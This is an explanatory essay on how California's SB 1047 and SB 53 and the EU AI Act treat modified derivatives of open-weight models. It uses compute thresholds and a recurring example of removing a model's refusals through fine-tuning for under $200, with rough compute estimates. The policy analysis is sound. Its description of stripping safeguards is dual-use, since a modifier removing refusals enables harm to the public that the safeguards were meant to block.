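The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to developers of "covered models", defined as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions) and cost more than $100 million. The bill also defined "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and modified copies that did not count as new covered models.

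Some of the developer's duties applied only to derivatives under its control. It had to secure them against theft and misuse, be able to shut them down, and report safety incidents affecting them within 72 hours. A developer that had published its weights would not have had to recall copies from other people's machines.

Other duties covered derivatives in general. Before release, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to describe how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm.

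For the largest open models, this would have legally required something like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million, on top of any damages. The bill would also have voided contract terms that shifted this liability to users, so a developer could not have used its licence to pass it on to the makers of derivatives.

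The bill would have made it riskier to release a model that other people could easily make dangerous, but it would have given developers no new power over copies they had already released. One objection is that a developer held responsible for what strangers do with its model may decide not to publish weights at all. The bill reduced this problem by requiring only reasonable care. It also excluded harms that the developer's release didn't materially enable, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

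Under SB 1047, a modifier took over the developer's role only after fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that one person had to reach the threshold alone. If ten companies had fine-tuned the same lineage in turn for $9 million each, none of them would have had any duties unless they were deliberately splitting the work.

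The definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It covers copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, $10 million pays for 10²⁵, so the definition would include only fine-tunes between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The legislature is unlikely to have meant to exclude nearly every fine-tune that people make. The developer would still have had to test for the removal of safeguards, because that duty had no minimum cost.

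### What California enacted instead

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the earlier bill as a stricter version of SB 53. The law requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. It also protects whistleblowers.

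SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and the focus on catastrophes. It dropped the category of derivatives and the duty to take reasonable care that they cause no critical harm. The requirement that developers be able to shut models down was gone by the summer of 2025, when a California Assembly committee noted that the bill at that point only required them to disclose whether they could.

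According to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), the 10²⁶ operations in the law's definition of a frontier model include any used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. But a person who adds a small fine-tune to someone else's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer, because the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power on the model.

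The original developer may still have to consider derivatives. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists expert-level help with making biological weapons among the catastrophic risks the law covers. A developer could hardly assess that risk for an open-weight model without asking what happens once someone removes its refusals. SB 53 mainly requires the developer to explain how it handles such risks, whereas the vetoed bill would have forbidden some releases.

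A more recent California bill, SB 1000, tries to reach later users through licences. *SB 1000 Everyone Is a Covered Provider Now*, a commentary on the bill, points out that a developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence has no licensees to cut off. The bill's ban on redistribution also depends on the developer being able to stop every later recipient from republishing a model, and open licences exist to prevent that kind of control.

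### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the market under its own name. The European Commission (2025) treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

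The Act accepts that a modified model can be a new model, but doesn't specify how much modification this takes. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission answered that a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, it uses the following test:

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

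If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁴ operations. A fine-tune that uses 10²⁰ operations reaches only one ten-thousandth of that.

Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 3 × 10²⁴ operations could train a model with 33 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier who trains all the weights would need about 5 trillion more tokens, a third of the original amount, to reach the threshold. Removing refusals takes far less training. Fine-tuning on 100 examples of 500 tokens each uses about 10¹⁶ operations, one hundred-millionth of the threshold.

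Even IBM's further training for Granite 3.1 came to only about 4% of the original training. Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare derivative that would exceed the threshold. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing power as the base model's, or nine times the threshold.

#### Why the Commission chose computing power

The Commission chose this test because it expects that this much further training will change the model noticeably and involve a lot of new data, which matters for copyright. For models with systemic risk, it also says the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification of this size will change the risk. The threshold is relative because the same fine-tuning data takes more computing power on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently.

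These are good reasons for using the amount of computing power to detect large gains in capability. They are much weaker reasons for using it to detect changes in safety, because removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power.

Modifiers who don't know how much computing power the original model took, and can't estimate it, use a different threshold. For a model without systemic risk, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²², which is thirty times lower than the usual threshold in the example. Oddly, a modifier can therefore become a provider sooner if the original developer kept its computing figure secret, though the small fine-tune still falls well short.

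The test also compares a single modifier's work with the original model. The guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't cover the case where ten people in a lineage each add 10%, for a total of three times the threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". When they do, their duties are usually limited to the modification, such as documenting the changes and summarising the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that a substantially modified version does too, so the modifier must meet all the extra requirements for such models.

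### What applies below the line

Most derivatives fall below the threshold, and the rules for them are less clear. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines state who is responsible for a modified model that doesn't count as new. This seems to imply that the original provider remains responsible, even though someone else made the change. For an open-weight model, that provider may not know the derivative exists. Orrick warns that if nobody updates the documentation, people may rely on a description that no longer fits the model's biases and risks.

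Original developers of open models also have fewer documentation duties. If a model has no systemic risk, its provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. To qualify for this exemption, the provider must release the model free of charge under a free and open-source licence, and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture, capabilities and limitations. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

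The Commission defines open-source licences more loosely than the Open Source Initiative does. It allows proportionate, safety-oriented limits on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer can therefore keep a well-drafted use restriction and still get the exemption. But the Commission rejects licences that require some users to get a separate commercial licence, so Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify.

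A licence can also affect who counts as the provider. If an original developer clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, the Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. The exclusion may do little to stop people from using the model, but it moves the legal duties to a company within reach of European regulators.

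The EU's voluntary Code of Practice helps providers show that they comply with the Act. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling downstream users about the risks. The Code therefore relies on measures that developers already had.

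#### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, test models and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

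It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, but for an open-weight model, the order wouldn't affect copies and derivatives that other people already have.

### Whether to regulate modifiers directly

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares the merits of the two designs with each other and with having no new regulation. Its "downstream developers" include anyone who modifies another organisation's model by changing its weights or adding tools around it.

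The best argument for placing duties directly on modifiers is that a regulator could act against the person who made a dangerous change. If only the original developer has duties, the regulator may have nobody to pursue when that developer met those duties and a modifier undid its work. A company could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do the training that the rules forbid the parent to do. California's vetoed bill would have let courts ignore such corporate arrangements in some cases. With direct duties, well-meaning modifiers would also know what they have to do, and a registration requirement alone would let regulators identify who is modifying models.

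Regulating modifiers has drawbacks, however, because they are numerous, varied and often small. Compliance costs could drive some of them out of the market and leave the largest companies stronger. A regulator would also struggle to supervise them all, so many might ignore the rules. Modifiers often know little about how the original model was made, and may not realise that they have damaged its safeguards, even when they can truthfully report that the data they used contained nothing harmful.

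Regulating original developers keeps the number of regulated companies small and builds on what some of them already do. The law could require them to monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, restrict modifications or leave a safety margin for changes that others are likely to make. But Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties would be impractical for open models. The main duties that still make sense are testing likely modifications before release and sharing information.

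Tort law, which lets people sue for harm caused by carelessness, needs no new regulator and can deal with risks nobody foresaw. But people can sue only after harm has occurred, and a victim may be unable to prove that a particular modification caused it. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because the cause is hard to prove. Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce, but people can ignore it.

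They recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both original developers and modifiers. When governments regulate original developers, the rules should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models. Regulators should then watch for harm and add duties for some modifiers if these steps aren't enough. These duties would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had another reason to believe the risk might be unacceptable. The modifier would have to register and show that the change didn't raise the risk too far, or that new safeguards dealt with it.

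This order makes sense for closed models, where the original developer can do a lot. It is less convincing for open weights, because by the time there is evidence of harm, the dangerous derivative will already be in circulation and no later rule can remove it.

### A cheap removal of safeguards

The table shows how each set of rules would apply if someone spent less than $200 to remove the refusals from an open-weight model and then published the result.

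| Rules | When a modifier has the duties of a developer or provider | Does the cheap removal count? | What the original developer must do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | After fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million | No | Take reasonable care before release, if the model is covered |
| SB 53 | After using more than 10²⁶ operations | No | Publish how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, if it is a large enough developer |
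| EU AI Act | After a significant change, usually indicated by more than a third of the original computing power | Probably not | Assess and reduce the risk, if the model has systemic risk |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | After knowingly altering a regulated model's safeguards in a significant way | Yes, if the original model is regulated | Consider likely modifications and add safeguards where feasible |

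The change doesn't trigger any of the rules based on computing power, a problem that Williams and colleagues warn such thresholds would have. The original model may also be too small for the stricter rules to apply. The example model was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than a thirtieth of California's threshold, so its developer wouldn't have to prepare for the removal under any of these laws.

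The EU's answer is less certain for a model with systemic risk. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) stress that the one-third test is only indicative, and that a cheap change may still alter a model's risks substantially. They cite two scholars who would count changing a model's weights to break its safeguards as a substantial modification. That view fits the Commission's broader criterion, but the Commission's FAQ suggests that it will rarely pursue anyone below the threshold. If it did, a hobbyist who had spent $200 would have to meet nearly the same requirements as the company that trained the model. A registration duty like the one Williams and colleagues propose would be more proportionate.

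Their test depends on what the modifier did to the safeguards, so it covers removal that takes few resources. But it works only if the regulator can find the modifier, and an anonymous uploader is unlikely to register. European law has a further gap because it treats a model as placed on the market only when someone supplies it "in the course of a commercial activity". Giving a model away can count as commercial activity, but a hobbyist who publishes one for fun may fall outside the rules.

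Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems intended to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this, and people who use AI systems to make such images. According to Mayer Brown's summary, the ban depends on a system's purpose and safeguards, so it applies to a company that fine-tunes an open image generator and sells it as a "nudifier" app, even if the company used little computing power. Because the ban applies to AI systems, it is less clear whether it covers someone who uploads only the modified weights.
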